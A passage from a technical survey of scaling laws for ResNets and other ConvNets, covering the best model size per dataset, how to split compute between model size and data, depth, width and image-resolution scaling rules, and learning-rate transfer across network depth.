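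D still stands for the number of images seen during training, and U stands for the number of different images in the dataset, so D/U is the number of epochs. The usual two-variable law from Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, does not contain U. It therefore wrongly implies that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would reach the irreducible loss E even with only a thousand different images.

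On a small dataset, making a network larger may stop improving its accuracy because the images contain no more information for it to use. In that case, an oversized network only wastes compute. A larger network may also overfit, which means it learns details of the training images that don't recur in new ones, so error on new images rises with size. Each dataset then has a finite best network size, and exceeding it isn't worthwhile at any compute budget.

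### The best size for each amount of data

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the best ResNet size directly in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They drew random subsets of ImageNet with 1 to 800 images per class, the largest containing 62% of the dataset. On each subset, they trained ResNets of many sizes to find the one with the lowest validation loss. They varied the depth from 10 to 200 layers and multiplied the number of filters by 0.0625 to 1.5, which gave networks of 89,000 to 121 million parameters.

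With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did no better than random guessing. Above that, error fell as a power law in the number of images. The exponent for cross-entropy (the loss that classifiers usually minimize) was −0.35, so doubling the dataset cut the loss by about 22%. The exponent was −0.309 for the share of images classified wrongly and −0.488 for the share where the right class was not among the network's first five guesses. These fits have no floor term (a constant that the error approaches as the dataset grows), so their exponents are not directly comparable with those from fits that include one.

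The best model size also followed a power law:

N ∝ U^0.573

Doubling the number of images required about 1.5 times as many parameters. A 32-fold increase, from 25 to 800 images per class, required 7.3 times as many. ResNets grew more slowly with data than the language models in the same study, which had scaling exponents of 0.69 to 0.92. Even the smallest subsets required a ResNet with at least 3.4 million parameters.

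One can turn this into a rule about compute by assuming a fixed number of epochs. D is then proportional to U, and with training compute C proportional to ND,

C ∝ N·U ∝ U^0.573 · U = U^1.573

N ∝ C^(0.573/1.573) = C^0.36

The number of images grows as C^0.64. With ten times the compute, the best model would have 2.3 times the parameters and train on 4.3 times the images. If compute per image grew faster than parameters, as it does from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the exponent for model size would be about 0.33 instead.

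Hestness and colleagues chose the best network for each dataset without counting training compute, so their result is not a compute-optimal allocation, even though it looks close to the ViT rule. A network half as large might have reached almost the same loss with half the compute, and their procedure would still have picked the larger one. An IsoFLOP experiment, which compares networks of different sizes at equal compute, would have revealed the difference.

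Three features of the experiment could also have shifted the 0.573. The researchers removed weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that limits overfitting, so their large networks probably overfitted sooner than normally trained ResNets would. They often ran out of GPU memory with the largest models on the largest datasets, so the best size for those datasets may be larger than the one they found. On subsets where every network guesses at random, the "best" size means little, so including those points in the fit would distort the slope.

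### A law with a penalty for overfitting

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that separates repetition from new data. With this section's symbols (they write D for the number of different images and T for the number seen), it is

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

The first two terms of h penalize a network that is too small and training that is too short. The third term penalizes overfitting, and this penalty grows with model size and shrinks as the dataset grows. L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses at random, or ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss below L₀, which matches the plateau that Hestness and colleagues saw on their smallest subsets. When h is small and the third term is negligible, the formula reduces to the law of Hoffmann and colleagues.

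Because L always rises with h, the network that minimizes h also minimizes the loss. Suppose that the dataset is fixed and training time is unlimited. The second term vanishes, and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αa/N^α = γc·N^γ/U^δ

N* = (αa·U^δ/γc)^(1/(α+γ))

So the best size is finite and grows as U^(δ/(α+γ)). The Baidu study measured this exponent as 0.573. With unlimited data and limited compute, the third term vanishes instead, and the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), as in the standard law. The two exponents share only α, so the first does not generally determine the second, and the conversion to C^0.36 is only a rough guide.

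Bryant and Liu fitted this law to ConvNets, though on a dataset much smaller than ImageNet. They trained PreActResNets, a close variant of ResNet with a different order of operations inside each block, on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in 100 classes. Their five networks ranged from 84,000 to 7.5 million parameters, with depth and width increasing together. They trained each network on 500, 2,000, 8,000, 25,000 and 50,000 of these images, and each run processed between 500,000 and 5 million images, counting repeats. They used weight decay and the usual random crops and flips. The paper also covers simple fully connected networks on handwritten digits, networks that simulate physical flow, and transformers on text.

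For the ResNets, the fitted exponents and their 95% intervals were:

| Exponent | What it controls | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | benefit of a larger network | 0.668 | 0.581 to 0.861 |
| β | benefit of longer training | 1.312 | 0.902 to 1.788 |
| γ | growth of overfitting with model size | 0.107 | 0.025 to 0.147 |
| δ | decline of overfitting with more images | 1.223 | 1.099 to 1.371 |

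Because γ is small, overfitting worsens slowly as the network grows. Making the network ten times larger raises the overfitting penalty by 28%, while making the dataset ten times larger cuts it by 94%.

### Growing the budget on a fixed dataset

These constants show how the best size should change as compute increases and the dataset stays the same. The table gives the best sizes for all 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, assuming that compute per image is proportional to the number of parameters. The last column gives the exponent relating the change in best size to the change in compute from the previous row.

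| Training compute | Best parameter count | Epochs | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 32 | |
| 3.1 | 2.0 million | 50 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 3.9 million | 86 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 7.9 million | 200 | 0.45 |
| unlimited | 13 million | unlimited | 0 |

In this table, the best ResNet size grows quickly with compute at small budgets, at a rate close to the C^0.66 that the fitted law gives for unlimited data. As the budget rises, the exponent falls towards zero, and nearly all the additional compute should go into longer training. A power law fitted to only the first three rows would therefore overestimate the best size at higher budgets.

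The table also shows that the best size for a dataset can differ greatly from the best size for a compute budget. With unlimited training, a network with 13 million parameters is best. With the compute in the first row, that network could complete only about 2.5 epochs, and a network with 1 million parameters would do much better. Hestness and colleagues measured the best sizes for unlimited training, so their sizes may be too large for anyone who cannot train to convergence.

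In this fit, a ResNet larger than the best size performs only slightly worse. With unlimited training, the predicted loss is 0.85 at 13 million parameters and 0.88 at 100 million. Halving the number of images raises the predicted loss from 0.85 to 1.11, even with the best network for the smaller dataset. On a dataset like this, the main drawback of an oversized ResNet is the compute it uses, and more images help far more than a better choice of size.

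The ceiling of 13 million parameters is very uncertain. It is beyond the largest network tested, and the last two rows of the table require more training than any run received. Varying γ across its interval while holding the other constants fixed moves the ceiling from about 140 million parameters to about 8 million. Of the five dataset sizes, only 8,000 and 25,000 images have a calculated best network size (0.7 and 4.3 million parameters) clearly inside the tested range.

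The fit also differs from the Baidu result in how fast the ceiling grows with data. Its constants give N* ∝ U^1.58 on CIFAR-100, while the Baidu result is U^0.573 on ImageNet. Even the most favourable ends of the published intervals lower the CIFAR-100 exponent only to about 1.1. ImageNet has 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-100, so scaling up the 13 million parameters would give about 80 million with an exponent of 0.573 and 2 billion with 1.58.

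Neither figure is a sensible prediction for ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes. The Baidu exponent is better evidence about ImageNet, because it comes from comparing many network sizes on each subset of ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 exponent depends on the exact position of a very shallow minimum. Weight decay may explain part of the difference, since it lets larger networks train on a given dataset with less overfitting.

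### Overfitting or a plateau

The CIFAR-100 runs do not clearly show whether larger ResNets get worse or just stop improving. Bryant and Liu also fitted an older law for repeated data, in which extra parameters and epochs help less and less but never hurt. On the data used for fitting, the two laws were almost equally accurate, with typical errors of 6.2% and 6.4%.

The new law predicted runs left out of the fit more accurately than the older law did. When the researchers held out the runs that used the most compute, the errors were about 8% for the new law and 9% for the older one. When they held out the runs on all 50,000 images, the errors were about 8% and 12%. In both tests, the new law had the lower error in a little under three quarters of repeated fits to resampled data. This is moderate evidence that there is a finite best size, but it is based on a single training run for each combination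 of network and dataset.

The paper's other experiments gave mixed results. For fully connected networks trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, the measured results, averaged over ten runs, were best at about 250,000 parameters, and the largest network tested had 74 million. For the physics networks, the fitted γ was zero, so size caused no overfitting. Whether a finite best size exists may depend on the architecture and the task.

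As models grow, measured error can also rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak appears where the network becomes just large enough to fit every training example. Bryant and Liu's law can't represent this peak, and they saw no sign of one in their experiments. They suggest that the peak may fall between the sizes they tested, and that using the lowest validation loss reached during training hides it. Someone who compares only final losses could see a ResNet get worse with size and wrongly conclude that it had grown past its best size.

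### Growing the dataset with the budget

The largest controlled set of runs on ResNets comes from the primate-vision study by Gokce and Schrimpf, who trained more than 600 networks from scratch. They used ImageNet and EcoSet, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and trained on the full datasets as well as on subsets with 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 images per category. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.3 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.7, so ten times the compute requires twice the parameters and five times the images.

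The study includes an unusually wide range of ResNets: the five standard models from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, 22 versions of ResNet-18 with between 1/16 and 4 times the usual width, and 11 with a different depth. All trained for 100 epochs with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. The study also covers EfficientNet, ConvNeXt, ViT, the early ConvNet AlexNet, and CORnet-S, a ConvNet with recurrent connections modelled on the brain.

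However, the exponents describe 1 minus a network's score for similarity to primates, not its classification error. Gokce and Schrimpf calculated this score by averaging five measures: how well the network's internal activity predicts recordings from each of four areas of the primate visual system, and how closely its mistakes resemble those of primates.

A score that levels off at high accuracy would not by itself change the best split of a budget, because if similarity to the brain depended only on accuracy, the most accurate network at each budget would still score highest. But the score also depends on the architecture, since some untrained ResNets and EfficientNets somewhat resemble the neural recordings. The behavioural part of the score follows accuracy closely, while the neural part levels off. Four of the five measures are neural, so the exponents mainly reflect the part less closely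 tied to accuracy.

The exponents are also not specific to ResNets. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted one joint law to networks from all the families and did not report a separate split for each. Except in fits made specifically for ConvNeXt and ViT, they kept runs from those two families only if the networks had trained on 300 images per category or on a full dataset. This filter apparently applies to the joint law too, so its runs on small datasets would all come from ConvNets (ResNet, EfficientNet, AlexNet and CORnet-S). That would make the law closer to a rule for ConvNets than the list of architectures suggests, though it is still an average over different designs.

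Because the number of epochs was fixed, the networks on small datasets also trained for far fewer steps. With 100 epochs and batches of 512, a network takes about 200 steps on 1,000 images and about 250,000 on all of ImageNet. The networks on small datasets therefore lacked training as well as images, and the fit can't separate the two effects. In terms of the law with an overfitting penalty, D and U always rose together.

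The C^0.3 rule is close to the C^0.36 rule derived from the Baidu study, and both apply when a larger compute budget comes with more images and the number of epochs stays constant. The agreement is mildly reassuring, given the different metrics. But someone who already uses all of ImageNet can't follow either rule, because ten times the compute would require between 5.5 and 6.4 million images, and ImageNet has only 1.28 million.

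### Differences between families

A follow-up study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested mostly the same networks against more brain data. It used eight sets of recordings from monkeys and humans, made with electrodes, brain scans and sensors on or near the scalp. Its main collection has 620 networks, made up of 217 ResNets, 128 ConvNeXts, 128 ViTs, 87 EfficientNets, and some AlexNets and CORnet-S models.

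The model families differed most when training data were scarce. CORnet-S scored well after very little training, while ViTs lagged. The gaps narrowed as datasets grew, and with enough data ViTs could overtake CORnet-S. Across the collection, adding parameters helped less than adding images and stopped helping sooner. Twelve ConvNeXts and ViTs from other sources, some trained on about 2 billion images, followed the curves fitted to the main collection. That collection is largely the one from 2025, so the study confirms the earlier pattern on new brain data but not with independent training runs.

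Gokce and colleagues also trained some networks further on the brain recordings. A small ViT usually improved the most, while ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-S gained little and sometimes got worse. This suggests that ViTs adapt more easily to a new training signal, but it does little to identify the best size. The study does not estimate how compute should be divided between model size and data for any family.

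Among ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and similarity to the brain was 0.67. This correlation is strong enough to make the C^0.3 rule relevant to classification, but too weak for the same exponent to apply to it unchanged.

### The allocation exponents compared

The table compares these results with the rules for ViTs and NFNets and with the IsoFLOP result for a game-playing ConvNet. The figure in brackets is how much model size grows when compute increases tenfold. Model size means parameters, except for the game-playing network, where it means training FLOPs per input.

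| Source | Networks | Metric | Data | Best size | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | ResNet | validation loss on ImageNet | dataset grows, epochs assumed fixed | C^0.36 (2.3 times) | low: converted from the best size per dataset |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | ResNet pooled with other ConvNets and ViTs | similarity to primate brain and behaviour | dataset grows, mostly 100 epochs | C^0.3 (2.0 times) | moderate for this metric, low for accuracy |
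| Bryant and Liu | PreActResNet | validation loss on CIFAR-100 | unlimited | C^0.66 (4.6 times) | low: every run repeated its images at least 10 times |
| Bryant and Liu | PreActResNet | validation loss on CIFAR-100 | fixed at 50,000 images | from about C^0.6 towards no growth | moderate for the slowdown, low for the numbers |
| Zheng and colleagues | residual ConvNet | performance in a video game | generated by the agent | C^0.44 (2.8 times) | good for the game, unknown for classification |
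| Smith and colleagues | NFNet | loss on JFT-4B | 4 billion images, up to 8 epochs | C^0.5 (3.2 times) | moderate: a rule of thumb without a fitted exponent |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | ViT | 10-shot ImageNet error | no repetition | C^0.4 (2.5 times) | moderate: depends partly on a convention |

The exponents for ResNets range from 0.3 to 0.66, which includes both the ViT rule and the NFNet rule, so they can't show that either rule is wrong for ResNets. Much of the spread comes from what happens to the data as compute grows, so it isn't good evidence of a difference between architectures.

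The fourth row is the closest match for someone limited to ImageNet, although its numbers come from much smaller images. It implies that a fixed exponent of 0.4 or 0.5 can be reasonable over a modest increase in compute but fail over a large one. Finding where the slowdown begins would require comparing different model sizes at equal training compute on a fixed set of ImageNet images, which none of the three ResNet studies did.

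## Depth, width and image resolution in ResNets

A rule for the best model size doesn't specify which dimensions to enlarge. For ViTs, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that the MLP dimension should grow fastest, then depth, then width. ConvNets show no such stable order. Researchers have enlarged them successfully by adding mostly depth, mostly width, or some of each, and the best choice depends on how long the network trains. The main ConvNet scaling studies didn't test whether the counterpart of the MLP dimension should grow fastest, because they all kept its ratio to the width fixed.

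### Matching the dimensions

| ViT dimension | Nearest counterpart in a ResNet | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | number of residual blocks | a ResNet has a separate number for each of its four stages |
| Width | channels at a block's input and output | channels double from stage to stage, so designers usually apply one multiplier to all stages |
| MLP dimension | channels in the middle of a block | narrower than the block's input in ResNet-50, wider in ConvNeXt |
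| Number of patches | positions in the grid, set by the image size | the grid shrinks from stage to stage |
| None | division of blocks among stages | a ViT has only one stage |

The division of blocks among stages, which the ViT rules don't cover, affects accuracy. When Liu and colleagues turned ResNet-50 into ConvNeXt, they changed the number of blocks per stage from 3, 4, 6 and 3 to 3, 3, 9 and 3. ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.8% to 79.4%, although compute per image rose by about a tenth.

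ConvNeXt has a better counterpart to the MLP dimension than the original ResNet. In the first stage of the network, Liu and colleagues replaced blocks that had 384 channels at the ends and 96 in the middle with blocks that had 96 at the ends and 384 in the middle. This reduced the width and increased the MLP dimension while keeping the number of weights in the 1×1 convolutions the same. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 80.6% in a network the size of ResNet-50, and from 81.9% to 82.6% in one the size of ResNet-200. We would expect a larger gain in the larger network from the ViT rule.

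Results from the RegNet family suggest the opposite. Dollár and colleagues compared RegNetY, whose blocks keep the same width throughout, with RegNetZ, whose blocks are four times wider in the middle. RegNetZ's advantage shrank from 2.2 percentage points at 0.5 billion multiply-adds per image to 0.8 points at 16 billion. The two blocks also differ in other details, such as the activation function, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the middle layer. Both also use fixed ratios, whereas under the ViT rule the ratio should rise with compute.

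### EfficientNet's compound scaling

The best-known rule for the shape of a ConvNet comes from Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*. Their compound scaling enlarges depth, width and image size together:

depth: d = α^φ

width: w = β^φ

image side: r = γ^φ, with α·β²·γ² ≈ 2

Here d, w and r are multiples of the baseline network's dimensions, and α, β and γ are constants unrelated to the exponents in earlier formulas. The user chooses φ according to the available compute. Width and image side are squared because compute rises with the square of each. Raising φ by one therefore roughly doubles the compute per image.

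Tan and Le set φ to 1 and ran a small grid search around their baseline, EfficientNet-B0. The best constants were α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. They then kept these constants and raised φ to produce the larger networks, B1 to B7.

This amounts to a power law for each dimension. One step multiplies compute per image by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.92, so depth grows as compute per image to the power ln 1.2/ln 1.92 = 0.28. The exponent is 0.21 for image side length and 0.15 for width. Depth grows faster than width, as in the ViT recipe, and the ratio of their exponents is almost the same (1.9 here, 2.0 for ViTs). This is weak evidence for a shared law, because compute rises with the square of width, so any rule that gives depth and width equal shares of the added compute produces a ratio of 2.

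Both methods produce power laws, but they obtain the exponents differently. Tan and Le inferred theirs from a single doubling of one small network. If their search had given 1.15 instead of 1.10 for width, the width exponent would have been 0.19 instead of 0.15. They acknowledge that searching around a larger network might give better constants, but thought it would take too much compute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each exponent to six sizes and three training lengths.

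Compound scaling allocates a given amount of compute per image and does not consider training length. The ViT formula allocates the compute for the whole training run, so some of any increase goes to processing more images. Compound scaling also varies the image size but fixes the expansion ratio inside each block, whereas the ViT study varied the expansion ratio and fixed the image size.

Tan and Le also tested their method on ResNet-50:

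| Change to ResNet-50 | Multiply-adds per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 billion | 76.0% |
| Four times the depth | 16.2 billion | 78.1% |
| Twice the width | 14.7 billion | 77.7% |
| Twice the image side | 16.4 billion | 77.5% |
| All three, by compound scaling | 16.7 billion | 78.8% |

Enlarging depth, width and resolution together was better than enlarging any one of them, by 0.7 points for ResNet-50 and by 2.0 points in a similar test on EfficientNet-B0. Increasing depth alone was slightly better than increasing width alone, but the deeper ResNet also used 10% more compute. These results support enlarging all three, though they don't show in what proportions.

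Dollár and colleagues varied the share of added compute that went to width, and divided the rest equally between depth and image size. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was similar for every share they tried below 100%, but substantially lower when all the added compute went to width. Results were similar for two RegNets, although widening alone hurt their accuracy less. With a width share of 80%, ten times the compute makes a network 2.5 times wider and 1.26 times deeper. This puts width ahead of depth, the reverse of the order for ViTs, with little or no loss of accuracy.

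### Training length and the choice between depth and width

In the broadest test of shape on ResNets, Bello and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with width multipliers from 0.25 to 2, depths from 26 to 400 layers and images from 128 to 448 pixels on a side. Each run lasted 350 epochs, with stronger regularization for larger networks.

Among the smaller networks, error fell roughly as a power law in FLOPs per image, and it mattered little whether the FLOPs came from depth, width or resolution. Among the larger networks, the power law no longer held, and networks with equal FLOPs differed widely in accuracy. The balance of depth, width and resolution therefore matters most at the sizes to which one would want to extrapolate. Dollár and colleagues may have found this balance so unimportant because they varied it mainly in networks of at most 4 billion multiply-adds.

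Bello and colleagues then compared depth with width directly. Starting from a 101-layer ResNet, they either deepened it to as many as 400 layers or widened it up to twofold, at four image sizes and three training lengths:

| Training length | Better way to enlarge the network |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs | width |
| 100 epochs | depth or width, depending on the image size |
| 350 epochs | depth, by a large margin at every image size |

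They compared the networks by accuracy at equal training time on TPUs rather than at equal FLOPs. In 350-epoch runs, widening a network sometimes lowered its accuracy. A scaling rule derived from 10-epoch runs to save compute would be wrong for a full training run.

Bello and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Widening a ResNet enlarges every stage, including the last, where each block has the most parameters. Added depth can instead go in the middle stages. The researchers added blocks to these earlier stages and report that this limited overfitting. Their ResNet-420 has 44 blocks in the second stage and 87 in the third, but only 4 in the last.

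Overfitting was certainly a problem in long runs. Extending the training of a ResNet-200 from 90 to 350 epochs without extra regularization lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 78.8%. Whether the number of parameters explains the difference between depth and width is less clear. By a layer-by-layer count, going from 101 to 400 layers multiplies compute by about 3.8 and parameters by 2.8, while doubling the width multiplies compute by about 4 and parameters by 3.9. The wide network therefore has only about 1.4 times as many parameters as the deep one. In Bryant and Liu's fit for small ResNets on CIFAR-100, a difference of that size would raise the overfitting penalty by about 4%, which seems too little to explain a large margin. Parameters in wide layers may be especially prone to overfitting, or there may be another cause.

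Regularization is one possible explanation. The 10-epoch and 100-epoch runs used only flips, crops and weight decay, while the 350-epoch runs added stronger image distortions, label smoothing and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's final features during training. The dropout rate was 25% at normal width and 75% at double width, regardless of depth. Bello and colleagues chose these rates based on preliminary experiments, so they probably helped the wide networks overall. Still, the short and long runs differed in more than the number of epochs, and in the long runs the wide networks trained with more dropout than the deep ones.

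The finding that long training runs favor depth is about residual networks, and extra depth does not help every ConvNet. He and colleagues showed this with plain networks, which have no skip connections. *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026), a small study of eight networks from three ConvNet families on CIFAR-10, also reports that the benefit of depth depends mainly on how the architecture connects its layers.

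### Image resolution

Bello and colleagues found diminishing returns from images larger than about 320 pixels on a side, and recommended increasing resolution more slowly than EfficientNet does. When they gave EfficientNets smaller images without changing depth or width, the networks had a better trade-off between accuracy and training time.

"More slowly" needs interpretation, because image resolution grows at nearly the same rate relative to compute in EfficientNet and in ResNet-RS, the family that Bello and colleagues built from their findings. In ResNet-RS, the image side doubles from 160 to 320 pixels while compute per image grows 28-fold, so the side grows roughly as compute to the power 0.21. From EfficientNet-B0 to B7, the exponent is 0.22. However, ResNet-RS uses much smaller images at any given level of compute. At about 70 billion FLOPs, it uses 256-pixel images, while EfficientNet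 uses 600-pixel ones. The lesson for someone choosing a ResNet is to start with smaller images than EfficientNet uses.

The table shows how much each dimension grows under four recipes when compute per image rises tenfold. The published ViT exponents refer to total training compute, so they are converted here by assuming that compute per image grows as total compute to the power 0.4.

| Recipe | Depth | Width | Middle of each block | Image side |
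|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 3.2 times | fixed |
| EfficientNet | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| Width-heavy scaling (80% share) | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| ResNet-RS, average over the family | 4.5 times | unchanged | unchanged | 1.6 times |

The three ConvNet recipes differ from one another in depth and width more than EfficientNet's differs from the ViT recipe. Yet each produced accurate networks on ImageNet, which suggests that a ConvNet's accuracy is not very sensitive to the exact proportions, at least over a tenfold range, unless the network is large and trains for a long time.

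The ViT study kept the grid of patches fixed, so it has no resolution exponent to compare with these. Enlarging a ResNet's images resembles shrinking a ViT's patches, but the effects differ. A ConvNet filter spans a fixed number of positions, so it covers a smaller part of the scene when the image is larger. Tan and Le argue that a ConvNet therefore needs more layers to cover the same objects, and more channels to capture the finer patterns. They found that, at equal FLOPs, widening a network worked better if it was already deeper and used larger images. Self-attention in a ViT reaches the whole image in every layer, so the argument for adding layers doesn't apply. As a result, the best depth may depend more on resolution in a ResNet than in a ViT.

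### Repeated data and the order of dimensions

Depth was favoured over width in both the ViT runs and the 350-epoch ResNet runs. But the ViT runs never repeated an image, which makes them more like the 10-epoch ResNet runs, where width was better. Bello and colleagues extend their result to large datasets, pointing out that earlier work with hundreds of millions of images and few epochs also widened its ConvNets, including a ResNet-152 with four times the usual width. That earlier work didn't test depth against width, but if the extension is right, ConvNets would, unlike ViTs, gain more from width than from depth on fresh data.

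However, training for more epochs increases both repetition and the total amount of training. Ten epochs of ImageNet cover about 13 million images, and 350 epochs cover about 450 million, counting repeats. The ViT runs used to fit the shape exponents covered 64 million to 256 million images, equivalent to 50 to 200 epochs of ImageNet. They resemble the longer ResNet runs in amount of training but the shortest in repetition. Adding width may have worked better than adding depth at 10 epochs because deep networks need more steps before their extra layers become useful. If so, adding depth could also work better on fresh data, given enough training, and the ResNet results would match those for ViTs.

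The studies also differ in their starting networks and in how they scaled them. Bello and colleagues enlarged one dimension of a ResNet that already had 33 blocks, whereas the ViT recipe enlarges all dimensions together, starting from a network with 10 layers. Even if the ideal proportions were identical, a network that is already deep would gain more from width than a shallow one would. And although the ViT recipe makes depth grow faster than width, the two account for nearly equal shares of the added compute in the attention layers, so following the recipe does not mean adding only depth.

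So these results are compatible, but they don't confirm a common rule. Separating the explanations would take a ResNet experiment with about 450 million images in which some runs use only new images and others repeat a small set.

### A ConvNet with the shape of a vision transformer

The differences in stages and block design make it hard to test the ViT rules on an ordinary ResNet. Liu and colleagues built a ConvNet, the isotropic ConvNeXt, that avoids most of these problems. It has no stages and works on a 14×14 grid throughout, like a ViT with 16×16 patches. It uses the widths of ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L (384, 768 and 1,024), and the middle of each block is four times as wide as its ends, as in a standard ViT's MLP.

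The depths are 18, 18 and 36 blocks, compared with 12, 12 and 24 layers in the ViTs. Attention holds a third of a ViT layer's weights, and the MLP holds nearly all the rest. A ConvNeXt block replaces attention with a depthwise convolution that has only 49 weights per channel, so the whole block has about as many weights as the MLP. Matching the ViT's parameters and compute therefore takes about 1.5 times as many blocks. The table gives the results after training on ImageNet alone.

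| Size | Parameters (ConvNeXt / ViT) | Multiply-adds per image (ConvNeXt / ViT) | Accuracy, isotropic ConvNeXt | Accuracy, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 22 / 22 million | 4.3 / 4.6 billion | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| B | 87 / 87 million | 16.9 / 17.6 billion | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| L | 306 / 304 million | 59.7 / 61.6 billion | 82.6% | 82.6% |

The two architectures are equally accurate at all three sizes, and both gain much less from B to L than from S to B. With the dimensions matched, replacing attention with convolution made no clear difference to how accuracy rose with size. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the ViT results come from other papers with their own training recipes. With only three sizes and one dataset, it also can't detect small differences in scaling exponents. The smaller gain from B to L is to be expected on ImageNet, where a lack of data may limit both architectures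 in the same way.

The standard ConvNeXt-B, which has stages, reaches 83.8% with 89 million parameters and 15.4 billion multiply-adds. It scores 1.8 points higher than the isotropic version of about the same size, and also beats the isotropic L. In this comparison, adding stages improves accuracy more than tripling the compute does, and the ViT rules have no counterpart for stages.

Even so, the isotropic ConvNeXt is the best available network for testing the ViT order, because it has all three ViT dimensions. One could repeat the star sweep of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues on it, varying one dimension at a time around a large network. If the exponents were near 0.60 for the middle of the block, 0.45 for depth and 0.22 for width, the order would not depend on attention. Running the sweep on both fresh and repeated images would show whether repetition changes the order.

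The sweep would be especially informative about width. Widening a ViT takes a lot of compute, partly because the attention weights grow with the square of the width. In an isotropic ConvNeXt, nearly all the weights are in the two 1×1 convolutions, which together have 2 × width × middle dimension weights, so enlarging the width or the middle dimension by the same factor adds about the same compute. If width still grew most slowly, it would have to be because extra width improves accuracy less, not because it adds more compute.

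### Learning rates across depths and widths

Comparing ResNets of different depths and widths is fair only if each network trains with a suitable learning rate. If the best rate falls as networks get deeper, a single rate tuned on a shallow network will make deeper ones look worse than they are. Porian and colleagues showed that, in language models, training settings that suit only some sizes can badly distort a scaling exponent.

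The shape studies mostly used one learning rate for all their networks. Bello and colleagues list the same peak rate, adjusted only for batch size, for every ResNet-RS from 50 to 420 layers. Dollár and colleagues also adjusted theirs only for batch size. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues repeated their ViT analysis for captioning, they picked one rate at which both the smallest and the largest network trained stably. Tuning the rate for each network would be better, but it multiplies the number of runs.

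An alternative is to design the networks so that one learning rate suits all of them. A method called μP does this for width, by setting the initial weights and learning rates so that training changes a wide network's internal values by as much as a narrow one's. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, showed that μP alone fails across depths. Their remedy is to shrink the correction that each of the L residual blocks adds to its input:

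y = x + F(x)/√L

Without the 1/√L factor, the variance of the sum grows with the number of blocks, because each block adds a roughly independent correction. Dividing by √L keeps the variance roughly constant. With this change, the best learning rate for residual ConvNets on CIFAR-10 stayed nearly the same across both width and depth, whereas it shifted with depth under the standard settings and under μP alone. Batch normalization, which ordinary ResNets have, partly corrected the shift, but the 1/√L factor gave more consistent results.

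Bordelon and colleagues also tested ViTs trained with μP and the Adam optimizer, and found that the learning rate transferred across depths with or without the 1/√L factor. Using one learning rate for a whole sweep may therefore do less harm with ViTs than with ResNets, though the published ViT exponents do not come from networks set up this way.

More surprisingly, the benefit of extra layers levelled off in ordinary ViTs but continued more steadily in those with the 1/√L factor. If that holds in longer training, the best growth rate for depth depends on how the network combines its layers, and the exponent of 0.45 is partly a property of the standard ViT design. A ConvNet sweep should use the same scaling of residual blocks as the ViT sweep it is meant to match.

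Later work also supports correcting for depth. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) also finds, in a simplified theory, that learning rates fail to transfer across depth in unscaled residual networks but do transfer with the 1/√L factor. In *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) leave the residual sum unscaled and adjust the learning rate instead. They derive that the best rate should fall with depth as L^(−3/2), whatever the width. On CIFAR-10, they measured exponents of −1.44 for ResNets and −1.34 for plain ConvNets.

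Whether the learning rate should fall with depth depends on how the network is scaled. Zhang and colleagues shrink only the initial weights of each block, so later updates still act at full strength and their effects build up with depth, which is why deeper networks need a lower learning rate. The factor in Bordelon and colleagues' design stays in place throughout training and weakens the updates too, so the learning rate can stay constant. Combining that factor with a learning rate that falls with depth would probably make the learning rate far too low.

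Going from 101 to 400 layers in Bello and colleagues' networks quadruples the number of blocks, from 33 to 132, so the learning rate under the L^(−3/2) rule would be one-eighth as high. Their networks have batch normalization and a different optimizer, so the true adjustment is probably smaller. But if they used one learning rate throughout their sweep, as they did for ResNet-RS, this most likely put the deep networks at a disadvantage. Increasing depth still worked better than increasing width in the long runs, so that result looks safe. The 10-epoch result, where increasing width worked better, is more doubtful.

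With all of these methods, the learning rate still needs checking when training length changes. Most of Bordelon and colleagues' runs lasted 10 to 20 epochs, and their theory assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with the network. Zhang and colleagues picked the best rate after a single epoch. In a compute-optimal sweep, larger networks usually train for longer, and Smith and colleagues found that the best rate for NFNets fell as runs got longer, especially for large models. A sweep could use the 1/√L factor to transfer the learning rate between network shapes, then retune it at each training length.

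## How fast error falls with more data in each architecture

The best split of compute between model size and data depends on how fast error falls as each grows. In the usual law, B/D^β is the error added by training on only D images. Architectures can differ in the constant B, the exponent β, or both. If a ResNet and a ViT differed only in their constants, the ViT's rule for increasing model size and data with compute would also hold for the ResNet, but from a different starting size.

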